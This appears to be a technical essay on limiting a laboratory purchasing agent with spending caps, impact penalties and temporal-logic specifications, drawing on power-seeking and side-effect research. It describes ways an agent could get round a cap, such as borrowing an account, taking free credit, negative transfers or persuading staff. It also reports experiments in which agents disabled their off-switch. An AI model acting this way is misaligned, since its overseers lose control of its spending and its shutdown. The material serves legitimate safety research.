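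Three papers partly answer this objection. Turner and Tadepalli's result covers many ways of deciding besides maximising reward. Krakovna and Kramar count only goals that fit the training record, so the designers' choices do matter, although drawing at random from those goals restores some of the neutrality. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues informally that training would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking. A system with such a goal would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, and the high reward it earned would strengthen the goal. If that is right, careful designers could produce a power-seeking agent without noticing. However, this argument is about how training works and does not depend on the theorems.

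Turner now agrees with part of the criticism. On his website, TurnTrout, he calls it unrealistic to assume that people who might specify one utility function might also specify every shuffle of it. He also thinks it is a mistake to treat a reward function as giving the agent a goal. Reward changes the system during training, but the system may end up pursuing something other than reward. In another TurnTrout post, he describes the focus on optimal policies as "misleading as an alignment frame" and recommends the 2022 paper over the earlier one because it might apply to realistic agents. He has added disclaimers to the earlier paper, and its revised abstract refers to agents' pursuit of "their objectives" instead of "the objectives we specify for them", the wording used in 2021.

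Most of this doesn't weaken the case for a budget, because a hard cap has to hold whatever the agent wants. Proving that the payment gateway blocks spending above the cap doesn't require knowing what share of goals would lead the agent to try to overspend. The agent's goal matters only for whether the cap is worth the trouble. The philosopher Christian Tarsney remarks in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. A laboratory can put a limit on a payment card so easily that a much smaller chance would justify it, and the risk of ordinary mistakes would justify it anyway.

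Thorstad also objects that some of the modelled threats have simple technical fixes. This weakens an argument for existential risk, but it doesn't count against a budget, which might be one of those fixes.

#### Whether a budget puts outcomes out of reach

In the theorems, an agent's power depends on which states it can reach. Money affects that power only if reaching some states in the world model depends on money.

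Suppose supplier B requires a $12,000 deposit to open an account. Without a budget, the agent can reach all four kits, and if it gives nearly full weight to the future, the POWER of its starting position is about 4/5, the expected best of four draws. With a $10,000 budget, the gateway refuses the deposit and the agent can reach only kit A. The budget therefore reduces POWER to 1/2, as intended.

Now suppose that a colleague in another department already has an account with supplier B and lends it to anyone who asks. The budget is the same, and the gateway would still refuse the deposit. But the agent can send an email, which costs nothing, and then choose among all four kits as before. Its POWER is still about 4/5, and the ledger records no spending. A specifier who left the email out of the world model would still calculate 1/2, which is correct only if effect exclusivity holds.

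Even a budget that an agent can't get around without a loss may lower POWER by less than one would expect. Suppose that 99 end states are in reach, again with independent, uniform rewards, and that a cap removes 90 of them. POWER falls only from 0.99 to 0.90, because the best of nine random options is usually still very good. But if exactly one of the 99 end states has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, the same cap lowers POWER from 1 to about 0.09, because the rewarded state has only a one in eleven chance of being among the nine that remain. The difference comes entirely from an assumption about goals that nobody has checked.

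An agent's power also depends on its skill. POWER assumes that the agent finds the best policy, and Turner and colleagues note that this assumption would give anyone who buys a lottery ticket the power to win. For real agents, they define a version that counts only policies the agent can find. One of their examples has five end states, two of which require actions that are nearly impossible to discover. With uniform rewards and no difference in resources, POWER is 1/2 for an agent that acts at random, 3/4 for one that knows how to reach three of the end states, and 5/6 for one that knows how to reach all five. So if the laboratory replaces its agent with a more capable model and keeps the limit at $10,000, the agent's power may well increase.

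Whether agents would seek resources at all is also in doubt. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow supposes that an agent's desires are random and asks which choices it will tend to make. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, towards keeping its present desires and, according to Thorstad, towards keeping options open. None of these is a bias towards power in general or money in particular. Thorstad similarly objects that Turner and colleagues' theorem concerns shutdown and open options, while the argument for danger depends on a claim about power over people.

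The best reply comes from Tarsney, who works with decision trees and so doesn't need the assumptions of reinforcement learning. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus others, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. He suggests that resources such as money, energy and compute might extend the set in every direction, since they help with almost anything. He admits that this link is somewhat tenuous, because supposing that a resource helps with *any* goal takes quite a bit of idealisation.

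The biases Gallow describes could make a budget matter even for an agent with no wish for power over anyone. An agent that dislikes leaving things to chance may order the same reagent from two suppliers in case one is late, or keep three months of gloves in stock. These precautions would use up whatever slack the budget left. Whoever sets the limit should probably assume that the agent will use all of it.

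#### Whether fewer outcomes mean less harm

POWER is an average over goals, but a safety specification is usually about the worst case. A budget could rule out forty harmless purchases and still let the agent buy the one bottle of solvent that could ruin a year of samples. That budget would lower the agent's POWER without changing the worst thing it could do.

The number also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad illustrates this by taking a model in which shutdown is a single end state and replacing that state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent does nothing but count sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most shuffles of the rewards favour going there. Either a real agent would go there too, which would give designers an easy way to make agents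 harmless, or a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, which would mean that counting states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

Judging a budget by the POWER it removes runs into the same problem. If the world model lists kit A in twenty colours, supplier A offers twenty end states and appears to give more POWER than supplier B. The modeller can avoid this by listing only differences that matter, but deciding which ones matter is then most of the work, and the theorem doesn't help with it.

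An agent can also gain power without people losing any. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who all like the same toppings and are so deferential that any of them could get a different pizza just by asking. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody is worse off. When people want different things and won't give way, they at least partly compete for power. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet understand formally when seeking POWER disempowers other agents. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

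For the laboratory, the worrying outcomes are those in which the agent prevails over the staff. A budget helps prevent them if they cost money to bring about, but the agent could talk the director into a bad contract while spending very little.

### Choosing the number

A specifier can at least use these results to compare two budgets that differ only in amount. Anything the agent can do with $5,000 a month it can also do with $10,000, so the smaller budget never gives it more lotteries to choose from. In Tarsney's framework, this means the smaller budget gives the agent no more power than the larger one, whatever its goals are.

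The comparison no longer works when the budgets differ in kind. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible positions can correctly predict, for every pair, which one an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. His proof uses two positions, which can be illustrated with four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. An agent that wants to avoid one bad outcome (worth 0, where the others are worth 1) has an expected value of 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. An agent that wants one particular outcome (worth 1, where the others are worth 0) has an expected value of 1/3 in the first position and 1/2 in the second. Which position is more powerful therefore depends on whether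 agents tend to be satisfied by many outcomes or by few.

This problem arises as soon as a specification limits two resources. One version of the laboratory's rules might allow $10,000 and 100 GPU-hours a month, and another $5,000 and 500 GPU-hours. Deciding which version limits power more tightly requires an assumption about the agent's goals. Combining dollars, GPU-hours and tokens into one "power budget" requires the same kind of assumption to set the exchange rates. It is safer to keep the caps separate and to count a new set as stricter only if at least one cap is lower and none is higher.

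The theorems are more useful for predicting what an agent might do about its own limit. An agent that could raise its budget from $10,000 to $20,000 without loss or risk would keep every option it had and might gain new ones. Tarsney's first result implies that it would have no reason to refuse, whatever its goal, and that for some goals it would have a reason to accept. Gallow objects that results of this kind can be trivial, since an ability to pursue one's ends that has no drawbacks is useful by definition. Tarsney answers that the results also imply that an agent that strictly prefers the better position will accept some loss or risk to get there. The laboratory should therefore expect the agent to try to change the setting that holds the number, influence the people who can change it and alter what counts as spending. It has a reason to protect all of these even if it chose the $10,000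 more or less arbitrarily. Experiments are needed to find out whether current AI systems behave this way.

Tarsney expects his results to be most predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would want such power, unless its prospects were already very good or seeking it meant giving up a great deal. If AI agents instead operate in a world like the present one, where even the strongest have no real chance of near-absolute power and seeking power is risky, the results may be of little use for predicting their behaviour. A purchasing agent with $10,000 a month is plainly in the second situation.

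The theorems therefore give a budget the least support where it is easiest to enforce. The prediction that a system will seek more power is strongest for one that might come close to absolute power, but such a system would also be the best at finding the free email. The gateway will probably hold against the laboratory agent, but the theorems give little reason to expect that agent to try to get around it. They also give no reason to prefer a limit of $10,000 to one of $8,000 or $15,000. That figure has to be based on other things, such as what the laboratory needs to buy and how large a monthly loss it could absorb.

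## Choosing between a cap and an impact penalty

The main alternative to a cap is an impact penalty, an amount subtracted from an agent's reward that grows with how much the agent changes its surroundings or what is possible in them. Unlike a cap, which limits the resources the agent uses, a penalty is meant to measure the agent's influence directly. If an agent buys the wrong $40 bottle of solvent and it ruins a year of samples, the purchase adds only $40 toward a spending cap, but a good impact penalty would be large.

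Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at step t as

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here r is the reward for the task, s_t is the state and a_t is the action. The function d measures how far the new state is from a baseline state s′, and β is the weight of the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a hard constraint because some tasks require irreversible changes. For example, a robot must break eggs to make an omelette, and a rule against all irreversible changes would forbid this however large the reward. With a penalty of the right size, the robot still breaks the eggs, but it walks round a vase when crossing a room because the detour reduces its reward only slightly.

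### Three measures of impact

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) propose comparing the world with the AI system to the world without it, using a huge list of facts, an approach they call "twenty billion questions". The list might include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. These facts are on the list because a system could hardly gain great power without disturbing some of them. Nobody has to care about the facts themselves or measure them.

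Let X be the event that the system comes on, ¬X the event that it does not, and V_w the complete list of answers in a possible world w. The measure is

R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

The penalty R is the largest difference the system makes to the probability of any one list of answers. The system estimates R itself and maximises U = u − μR, where u is its score for the task and μ is the weight on the penalty. Because R compares probabilities, the system isn't penalised for chaotic effects. If it makes breakfast for a capricious voter who then decides a close election, the breakfast may have changed the result, but R stays low because nobody could have predicted how.

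The formula can miss large changes because, with billions of questions, any particular list of answers is very unlikely. Suppose a million lists are equally likely without the system, and a completely different million are equally likely with it. The system has changed the world in every possible case, but no list's probability has changed by more than one in a million, so R is only 0.000001. Adding up the differences instead of taking the largest would detect the change. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that "softer" versions of the formula could work, but do not develop one.

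Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, concerns what the agent can still bring about:

d_RR(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) · Σ_s max(Reach(s′_t; s) − Reach(s_t; s), 0)

S is the set of all states and |S| is its size. Reach(x; s) is the highest expected value of γ_r^N that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps from x to s and γ_r is a discount rate that makes distant states count as less reachable. If γ_r is 1, Reach is the highest probability of ever getting from x to s. Suppose the laboratory's world model has 100 states, all reachable at first, and a certain sample is intact in 40 of them. If the arm drops the sample, those 40 states become unreachable and the measure is 0.4. A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, so it gives the same score for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

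In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) replace states with goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation, the designer picks auxiliary reward functions R_1, R_2 and so on, which can be random. Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect under R_i if it took action a in state s and then pursued R_i as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing.

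Penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a)/Scale(s)

R is the reward for the real task and λ is the weight. Dividing by Scale stops the result from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. The agent never pursues the auxiliary goals, which are used only to measure what it could do. POWER is a similar measure, but here a gain on one goal cannot cancel a loss on another. Turner and colleagues reason that if the designers specified the wrong task, an agent that can still pursue many random goals will probably be able to pursue the right one after a correction.

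Relative reachability penalises only losses of ability, while attainable utility preservation also penalises gains. Turner and colleagues include gains because an agent that expects the staff to switch it off could keep its abilities by hiding from them, and a measure that counted only losses would not penalise that.

### Choosing a baseline

Using the starting state as the baseline is the obvious choice, and it makes the agent responsible for everything that changes. If a technician uses up a bottle of solvent, the states with a full bottle become unreachable, so the laboratory agent has a reason to stop the technician. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline with a sushi dish on a conveyor belt moving towards a hungry customer. Agents with relative reachability or attainable-utility penalties took the dish off the belt, although they could have reached their own goal just as quickly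 without touching it.

Another option, the inaction baseline, is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. This removes the agent's reason to interfere but gives it a reason to undo good work. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. With this baseline, several versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because it would have broken if the agent had not acted.

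A badly designed impact penalty can be worse than none. Krakovna and colleagues scored an agent 1 for the desired behaviour and 0 for the bad behaviour, then averaged the scores over 20 runs. Without a penalty, the agent averaged 0.8 in the sushi test and 0.98 in the vase test. A relative reachability penalty with the wrong baseline reduced both averages to 0. The wrong baseline was the starting state in the sushi test and inaction with discounting in the vase test.

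The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that one step. It avoids both problems, but doing nothing may itself be dangerous. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) gives the example of an AI driver that decides that letting go of the wheel is the least disruptive action. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a car on a winding road will crash if the driver does nothing, so the driver would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

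Stepwise inaction also misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. The remedy is to simulate several steps of inaction, both with and without the action first, and compare the results.

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five small grid worlds, each with one possible harmful side effect. The agent received 1 for completing the task, and the experimenters secretly deducted 2 for the side effect. With 30 random auxiliary goals, stepwise inaction and nine-step simulations, attainable utility preservation avoided all five side effects. When the same method counted only losses, the agent disabled its off-switch. Relative reachability with the inaction baseline failed in two worlds. In one, the agent disabled the off-switch, and in the other, it put a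 rescued vase back on the conveyor belt.

A version that learned by trial and error, without simulating ahead, also disabled the off-switch. Turner and colleagues explain why with an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. The agent has two steps to disable the switch. With their discount rate of 0.996, disabling it now has a value of 250, while doing nothing now and disabling it at the next step has a value of 249. The penalty is the difference between these values, which is only 1, even though the agent would be switched off if it never disabled the switch.

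These worlds were tiny, and the planning agents had perfect models of them. Krakovna and colleagues also tried eight values of β for each penalty in each test and kept the one that scored best on a measure hidden from the agent. A laboratory with such a measure of good behaviour would have much less need for an impact penalty.

### Larger tests

Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife to test side effects in a more complicated world. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for creating patterns in marked places or removing red cells. The grid also contains fragile green patterns that earn no points, and SafeLife tests whether the agent leaves them alone without being told to.

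Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network produced from what the agent saw while moving at random. They compared the agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty:

| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, static level | 28% | Higher |
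| Create patterns, static level with more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns, level with cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells, static level | About 75% | About the same |

The best result came from the task used to tune the settings, and a little over half of the side effects remained in a separate set of runs on that task. In tests on the static training levels, a crude penalty for any difference from the starting grid prevented more side effects than attainable utility preservation did. But on training levels where new cells kept appearing, the agent with the crude penalty wandered about and usually earned no reward.

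Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply a similar penalty to language-model agents from outside. The agent scores several possible actions, and weaker models, the overseers, score them too. For each action a, the penalty is

Δ(s, a) = Σ_i |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a_0)|

where q_i is the score from overseer i and a_0 is a cautious default, such as doing nothing. The system then carries out the action with the highest U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is the agent's own score. The weight adjusts itself after every step:

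λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ℓ_t − α)

Here ℓ_t is the harm observed, between 0 and 1, α is the average that the user will tolerate, and η sets how fast the weight changes. Harm above α raises the weight and harm below it lowers it. Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm over n steps is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ_0)/η + 1)/n

where λ_0 is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the system always choose the default. If λ̄ is 1, λ_0 is 0 and η is 0.1, the bound exceeds α by 0.11 after 100 steps and by about 0.001 after 10,000. The basic proof assumes that someone observes the harm exactly after every step, that the default is harmless, and that the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from it.

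In a text adventure with ethical choices, the unconstrained agent committed avoidable violations, as classified by a language model, at a rate of 21.5%. With targets of 5%, 10% and 15%, the rates were 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%. At the 15% target the agent earned about as much reward as without the penalty (55.5 against 54.0), but at the 5% target it earned only 39.5. In a coding test where an agent was sometimes instructed to plant security flaws, the rate of flawed code also stayed fairly close to the target.

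This guarantee is more like an expected cap than a hard one. At a target of 5%, the laboratory agent could make 50 bad purchases in 1,000 and still comply. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

### A free cloud credit

Suppose a cloud provider offers the laboratory agent $1,000 of free credit. The agent pays nothing to accept it, so the $10,000 spending cap does not apply, and the laboratory's job queue does not count work on the provider's computers.

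A holding limit may forbid an agent from accepting the credit. If the $15,000 limit includes what others owe the agent, an agent with $14,500 must refuse the credit and one with $9,000 may accept it. If the limit covers only cash, both may accept it.

Relative reachability counts only lost options, so an AI system that accepts a $1,000 computing credit gets no penalty as long as accepting it rules nothing out. The "twenty billion questions" method measures impact by how much the answers to a long list of questions about the world change. The result depends on the list, but $1,000 of computing would hardly change the answers to questions about air pressure and stock exchanges.

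Attainable utility preservation penalises the agent for accepting the credit, because the credit would let it achieve more. Suppose the three auxiliary goals are running long simulations, keeping the glove cupboard full and sorting an image archive, and each is worth 10 if the agent does nothing. With the credit, they are worth 14, 10 and 12, so Penalty is 4 + 0 + 2 = 6. Scale is 30. With λ at 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues used in the grid worlds, the agent loses 0.67 × 6/30, or about 0.13. If the credit is worth 0.2 to its purchasing task, the agent accepts it at this λ but would decline it at a λ of 1.5, where it would lose 0.3.

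These figures assume that the offer expires immediately. If it stays open for a month, an agent that does nothing today can accept tomorrow, so doing nothing is also worth almost 14, 10 and 12, and the penalty nearly disappears. This is the off-switch problem again. To restore the penalty, the laboratory would have to simulate the agent doing nothing until the offer has expired.

A simpler remedy is to count credit at face value when the agent accepts it. The $1,000 would then come out of the monthly budget, provided the gateway must approve new accounts as well as payments.

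### Refusing an action or charging for it

A cap differs from an impact penalty in what it measures and in what happens at the limit. Designers can combine these choices in other ways. The laboratory could refuse any action for which Penalty/Scale is above 0.1, which would turn attainable utility preservation into a hard cap, or it could let the agent exceed $10,000 at a cost to its reward. The choice of measure determines how much someone has to model and which harms get through:

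| Method | What someone has to model | What a proof can show | Harm that can get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap or holding limit | How the meter adds up payments or holdings | The total never exceeds the cap, given effect exclusivity | Cheap or free harm, such as the wrong solvent |
| Relative reachability | Which states each action opens or closes | The penalty is zero if no state becomes harder to reach than in the baseline | Gains in the agent's power |
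| Attainable utility preservation | How well the agent could pursue each auxiliary goal | The agent's estimates settle down as it learns | Harm that leaves the agent's own abilities intact |
| Twenty billion questions | The probabilities of the answers with and without the system | No bound on harm so far | Changes that none of the questions cover |

If the laboratory agent leaked confidential results, for example, it could still do nearly everything it could do before, so attainable utility preservation might penalize the leak very little. Relative reachability could penalize it more, since nobody can undo it, but only if the world model recorded who knew what.

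None of these penalties has been proven to keep total impact below a chosen figure. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, presents attainable utility preservation alongside his power-seeking theorems, but says he has no approach that reliably prevents power-seeking. An agent might also avoid a penalty by creating a second agent to act for it.

A penalty is more flexible than a hard cap. When the freezer with ten years of samples breaks down on the 30th of the month, a hard cap blocks a replacement that would take spending to $10,001. An agent under a penalty can weigh the samples against the cost. But a large enough reward can also justify any amount of impact. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore want the task score u to have an upper bound that the system can get close to fairly easily. If u lies between 0 and 1 and μ is 10, an action with R above 0.1 has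 a total score below zero, which is worse than doing nothing. The penalty then works much like a hard cap, but only on the system's own estimate of R.

Someone still has to choose the penalty's weight, μ. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a very high μ and lowering it until the system does something useful, but they do not think this is especially safe. The system might do nothing through a million small reductions and then go straight to dangerous behaviour at the next one. There may be no safe setting, since even the news that an AI had done something could affect economic policy or the development of AI.

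In the experiments, too high a weight made the agent useless. In the grid worlds, when λ was above 1, the agent never completed a task that ended the episode, because finishing would have left it unable to pursue any auxiliary goal. In SafeLife, the agent stopped moving at the highest weights. *RLVP* (2026) describes the same problem with penalties for breaking checkable rules. When the agent trained on the penalty alone, its success rate fell to zero in every run.

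The right weight λ also depends on the scale of the reward. Turner and colleagues prove that if the main reward is multiplied by a constant, λ must be multiplied by the same constant to keep the agent's behaviour unchanged. If the laboratory doubled the reward for purchasing, the cloud credit would be worth 0.4, and the agent would accept it even with λ at 1.5. Doubling the reward would not affect the $10,000 cap.

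### Limited means and limited goals

A common objection to resource limits is that they leave an open-ended goal in place. An agent that wants the best possible chess program can always benefit from more computing power, so it has a reason to run a successor on another machine, exploit a bug in the meter or persuade someone to raise the cap. The designers are then relying on the agent not finding a way around the limit. According to this objection, they should instead give the agent a goal that needs few resources.

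The bounded score u is one way to limit the goal. The laboratory could give the agent a score of 1 if 200 boxes of gloves arrive by Friday and 0 otherwise, so that a thousand boxes would score no higher than 200. An agent that maximises its expected score may still place a second, independent order in case the first is late, even if this only raises its chance of success from 99% to 99.99%. A limited goal therefore also needs to specify what chance of success is good enough.

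Designers also have a hard time knowing whether an agent has the limited goal they intended, because different goals can fit the same training record, as in the CoinRun example. An external cap works without this knowledge, since the payment gateway rejects an order over the limit whatever the agent's goal is.

A penalty inside the agent's own reward is more exposed to tampering by the agent. Armstrong and Levinstein's system calculates the penalty, R, with its own probability estimates, and they worry about what would happen if it modified the part that produces those estimates. Overman and Bayati propose a penalty outside the agent, which doesn't depend on the agent's goals in the same way but does depend on the overseers noticing that an action is unusual.

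The reply in defence of caps holds only for effects that pass through the boundary. Outside it, the agent's goal largely determines how hard it looks for credit, favours and people to persuade. This is a good reason to limit both means and goals, as Omohundro recommended, especially since limiting the goal can be easy. For example, if the laboratory gives its agent a shopping list instead of telling it to get the best equipment it can, the agent has less reason to look for free cloud credit.

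## Writing the limit as a formal property

A payment gateway can enforce a cap without information about the agent's goal, but it needs a more exact rule than "spend no more than $10,000 a month". That wording leaves unclear whether a signed but unpaid lease counts and when the month begins. A formal property defines these points precisely enough for a program to check the agent's recorded actions against it.

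### Adding a counter

The usual method is to add a counter to the description of the system. Let d be the dollars that the laboratory agent has committed since the start of the month. The counter goes up by the full price whenever the gateway accepts an order, and it returns to 0 at midnight on the first. The cap is then a statement about the counter:

always (d ≤ 10,000)

An invariant is a statement that must be true in every state the system can reach. Temporal logic adds terms about time, such as "always", to ordinary logic. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes it as the dominant specification language in work on verifying language-model agents.

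*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) limits language-model agents by requiring c_i(t) ≤ b_i for every resource i, where c_i(t) is the amount used by time t and b_i is the budget. But it also counts a contract as violated once c_i ≥ b_i, so an agent that uses exactly its budget satisfies the constraint and violates the contract.

The specifier also has to say which numbers the counter accepts. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a software library that controls which tools a language-model agent can use at each stage of a task. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own allowance by handing another agent a negative share of its budget. In the laboratory, an order for −$3,000 would lower d by 3,000 and let the agent spend another $3,000. The specifier must also decide whether refunds lower d, which determines whether the cap limits net spending or the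 total the agent orders in the month.

### Why a finite record shows any violation

If the agent breaks the rule, some order must be the first to take d above 10,000. The record up to that order proves the violation, and nothing the agent does later can undo it. Rules like this are called safety properties, a technical term that doesn't imply that the rule makes anyone safe.

Many sensible rules are not safety properties. No finite record can prove that an agent has broken the rule "the agent eventually pays every supplier", because a missing payment might still arrive later. The same is true of "spending averages at most $10,000 a month in the long run", because later months of low spending can always make up for an expensive one. Adding a deadline often helps. "The agent pays every supplier within 30 days" is a safety property, because by day 31 the record shows whether the agent has paid.

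This is also why a gateway can enforce a cap one order at a time. If the price is known in advance, the gateway only has to refuse the order that would break the rule. Token use often isn't known in advance because, as Ye and Tan point out, a provider reports the number of tokens only after a call to the model ends. In one of their trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it. To keep the invariant true, the gateway can accept an action only if the current count plus the most the action could add is within the budget.

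### Totals, rates and holdings

Suppose the agent places order k at time t_k and commits x_k dollars. The three kinds of limit then look like this:

- **Budget:** at every time t, the sum of x_k over all orders placed so far in the current month is at most B.
- **Sliding-window rate:** at every time t, the sum of x_k over all orders with t − W < t_k ≤ t is at most B, where W is the length of the window.
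- **Holding limit:** at every time t, what the agent held at the start, plus everything it has gained, minus everything it has given up, is at most L.

The laboratory agent began with three budgets and a rule about the arm. Earlier sections suggested an hourly spending limit and a holding limit as well. Together they make this specification:

| Limit | Quantity to track | Property |
|---|---|---|
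| Monthly spending | d: dollars committed since the first of the month | always (d ≤ 10,000) |
| Computing | g: GPU-hours used or reserved since the first | always (g ≤ 500) |
| Language model | n: tokens used or reserved since the first | always (n ≤ 50,000,000) |
| Robot arm | A: all points that the arm and its load occupy | always (A lies inside the room) |
| Hourly spending | w: dollars committed in the last 60 minutes | always (w ≤ 200) |
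| Holdings | h: dollars in the account plus what others owe the agent | always (h ≤ 15,000) |

Comparing the rules reveals a conflict. The hourly limit forbids any single order above $200, so the agent could never buy a $900 instrument, even though the monthly budget would cover it. The laboratory would have to raise the hourly limit or exempt orders that a person has approved.

For the arm, signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for continuous measurements, gives the margin by which a run kept or broke a rule, as well as a yes or no. If the arm's closest distance to the edge of its permitted space was 3 centimetres, the margin is 3 centimetres, and if it went as far as 1 centimetre outside, the margin is −1 centimetre. The laboratory could use a shrinking margin as a warning.

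The rate limit needs the most memory. A monthly budget needs one number, while a 30-day window needs the date and amount of every order in the last 30 days, because each order drops out of the window at its own time. An allowance that refills steadily can replace the window and takes less memory, because the gateway stores only the balance and the time of its last update. If the allowance holds at most $5,000 and gains $5,000 over 30 days, the agent can never spend more than $5,000 at once, but it can spend up to $10,000 in 30 days by using a full starting balance and everything added since.

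### Hard, probabilistic and expected caps

All the properties in the table are hard caps. Let C be the month's total spending and B the limit. The specifier can choose between:

- **Hard cap:** P(C ≤ B) = 1
- **Probabilistic cap:** P(C ≤ B) ≥ p
- **Expected cap:** E[C] ≤ B

The standard setting for this choice is a constrained Markov decision process, which gives every action a cost as well as a reward and limits the accumulated cost. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, observe that researchers have worked almost entirely on caps on expected cost and on probabilistic caps. Caps on expected cost are the subject of Altman's 1999 book on these processes.

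An agent that spends nothing in 99 months out of 100 and $1,000,000 in the other meets an expected cap of $10,000 a month. It also meets a probabilistic cap with p = 0.99, because that cap doesn't limit the amount of overspending. The laboratory also can't prove a violation of the expected cap from any single record, since the $1,000,000 month might be the rare one that the average allows.

An expected cap limits how often spending can be very high. Because spending is never negative, an average of $10,000 a month means that the total can reach $1,000,000 in at most 1% of months. But an expected cap must be far lower than the hard cap it is meant to imitate. To ensure by this reasoning that spending reached $10,000 in at most one month in a thousand, the laboratory would have to set the expected cap at $10. McMahan and Zhu prove more generally that a policy that is optimal under an expected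 or probabilistic cap can exceed a hard cap by any amount, and that lowering the limit to compensate can make the agent arbitrarily worse at its task.

Probabilistic caps suit quantities that nobody can control exactly, such as the position of a physical arm. The laboratory might require the arm to stay in the room with probability at least 0.999999 over a year. The laboratory should state the period, because a 99% chance of compliance each month leaves about an 11% chance of at least one breach in a year, if the months are independent.

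Probabilities can also help set the limit. Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, study how to find the smallest budget that is sufficient with a given probability. With a model of its purchasing needs, the laboratory could calculate the budget that would cover them in 95% of months and make it a hard cap. In the other 5%, the agent would have to leave something unbought or ask for more money.

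### What a hard cap costs

An agent under a hard cap has to remember what it has spent. Suppose it must first buy reagents, which will cost $4,000 or $8,000 depending on a price it can't predict, and may then buy a $5,000 instrument. If it remembers what the reagents cost, it can buy the instrument only when they cost $4,000, for a total of $9,000, which is within the cap. Without that memory, it must never buy the instrument, because it might spend $13,000 and exceed the cap.

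Adding the counter to the state fixes this. McMahan and Zhu replace each state s with a pair (s, c), where c is the amount used so far, and remove every action that could take c above the limit. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process, which standard methods can solve, but it may have far more states than the original.

Suppose the laboratory's world model has 100 states. If d counts whole dollars from 0 to 10,000, it can take 10,001 values, so the model grows to about a million states. Adding a counter for whole GPU-hours and another for thousands of tokens brings the total to about 25 trillion. Haase and Kiefer describe this growth as exponential in the length of the input, because each extra digit in the budget multiplies the number of possible counts by about ten.

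Counting in units of $100, 10 GPU-hours and a million tokens reduces the same model to about 26 million states, but rounding causes errors. McMahan and Zhu round each cost down, which preserves the best plan but can hide some overspending. Over 40 orders, rounding down to the nearest $100 could hide almost $4,000, so the laboratory would have to plan with a budget of $6,000 to keep the real total within $10,000. In McMahan and Zhu's experiments, the exact method took about a minute on a 15-step problem with arbitrary fractional costs. A version that could exceed the budget by up to 10% handled 100 steps in about two seconds.

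Choosing the best purchases under a hard cap is a form of the knapsack problem, which involves packing the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. The problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case. With two or more limits, even finding a plan that complies can be NP-hard. The laboratory avoids this second difficulty as long as the agent can always do nothing for free. If an equipment lease has monthly charges, doing nothing is no longer free, which is another reason to count the lease's full cost when the agent signs it.

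Finding the best plan or analysing everything the agent could do requires this computation, but the gateway's check does not. The gateway adds the next price to d and compares the total with 10,000, however many states the world has.

### Resources that come back

The counters for dollars and tokens only go up within a month. Other resources can return, as when a battery recharges, a supplier pays a refund, or an allowance refills. Computer scientists study this with energy games, in which two players take turns moving a marker along the arrows of a graph. Each arrow adds to or subtracts from one or more stocks. Player 1 wins if no stock ever falls below zero, whatever Player 2 does. In a model of a budget, the stock is the remaining allowance, Player 1 is the agent's controller, and Player 2 is everything outside its control, such as prices and breakdowns.

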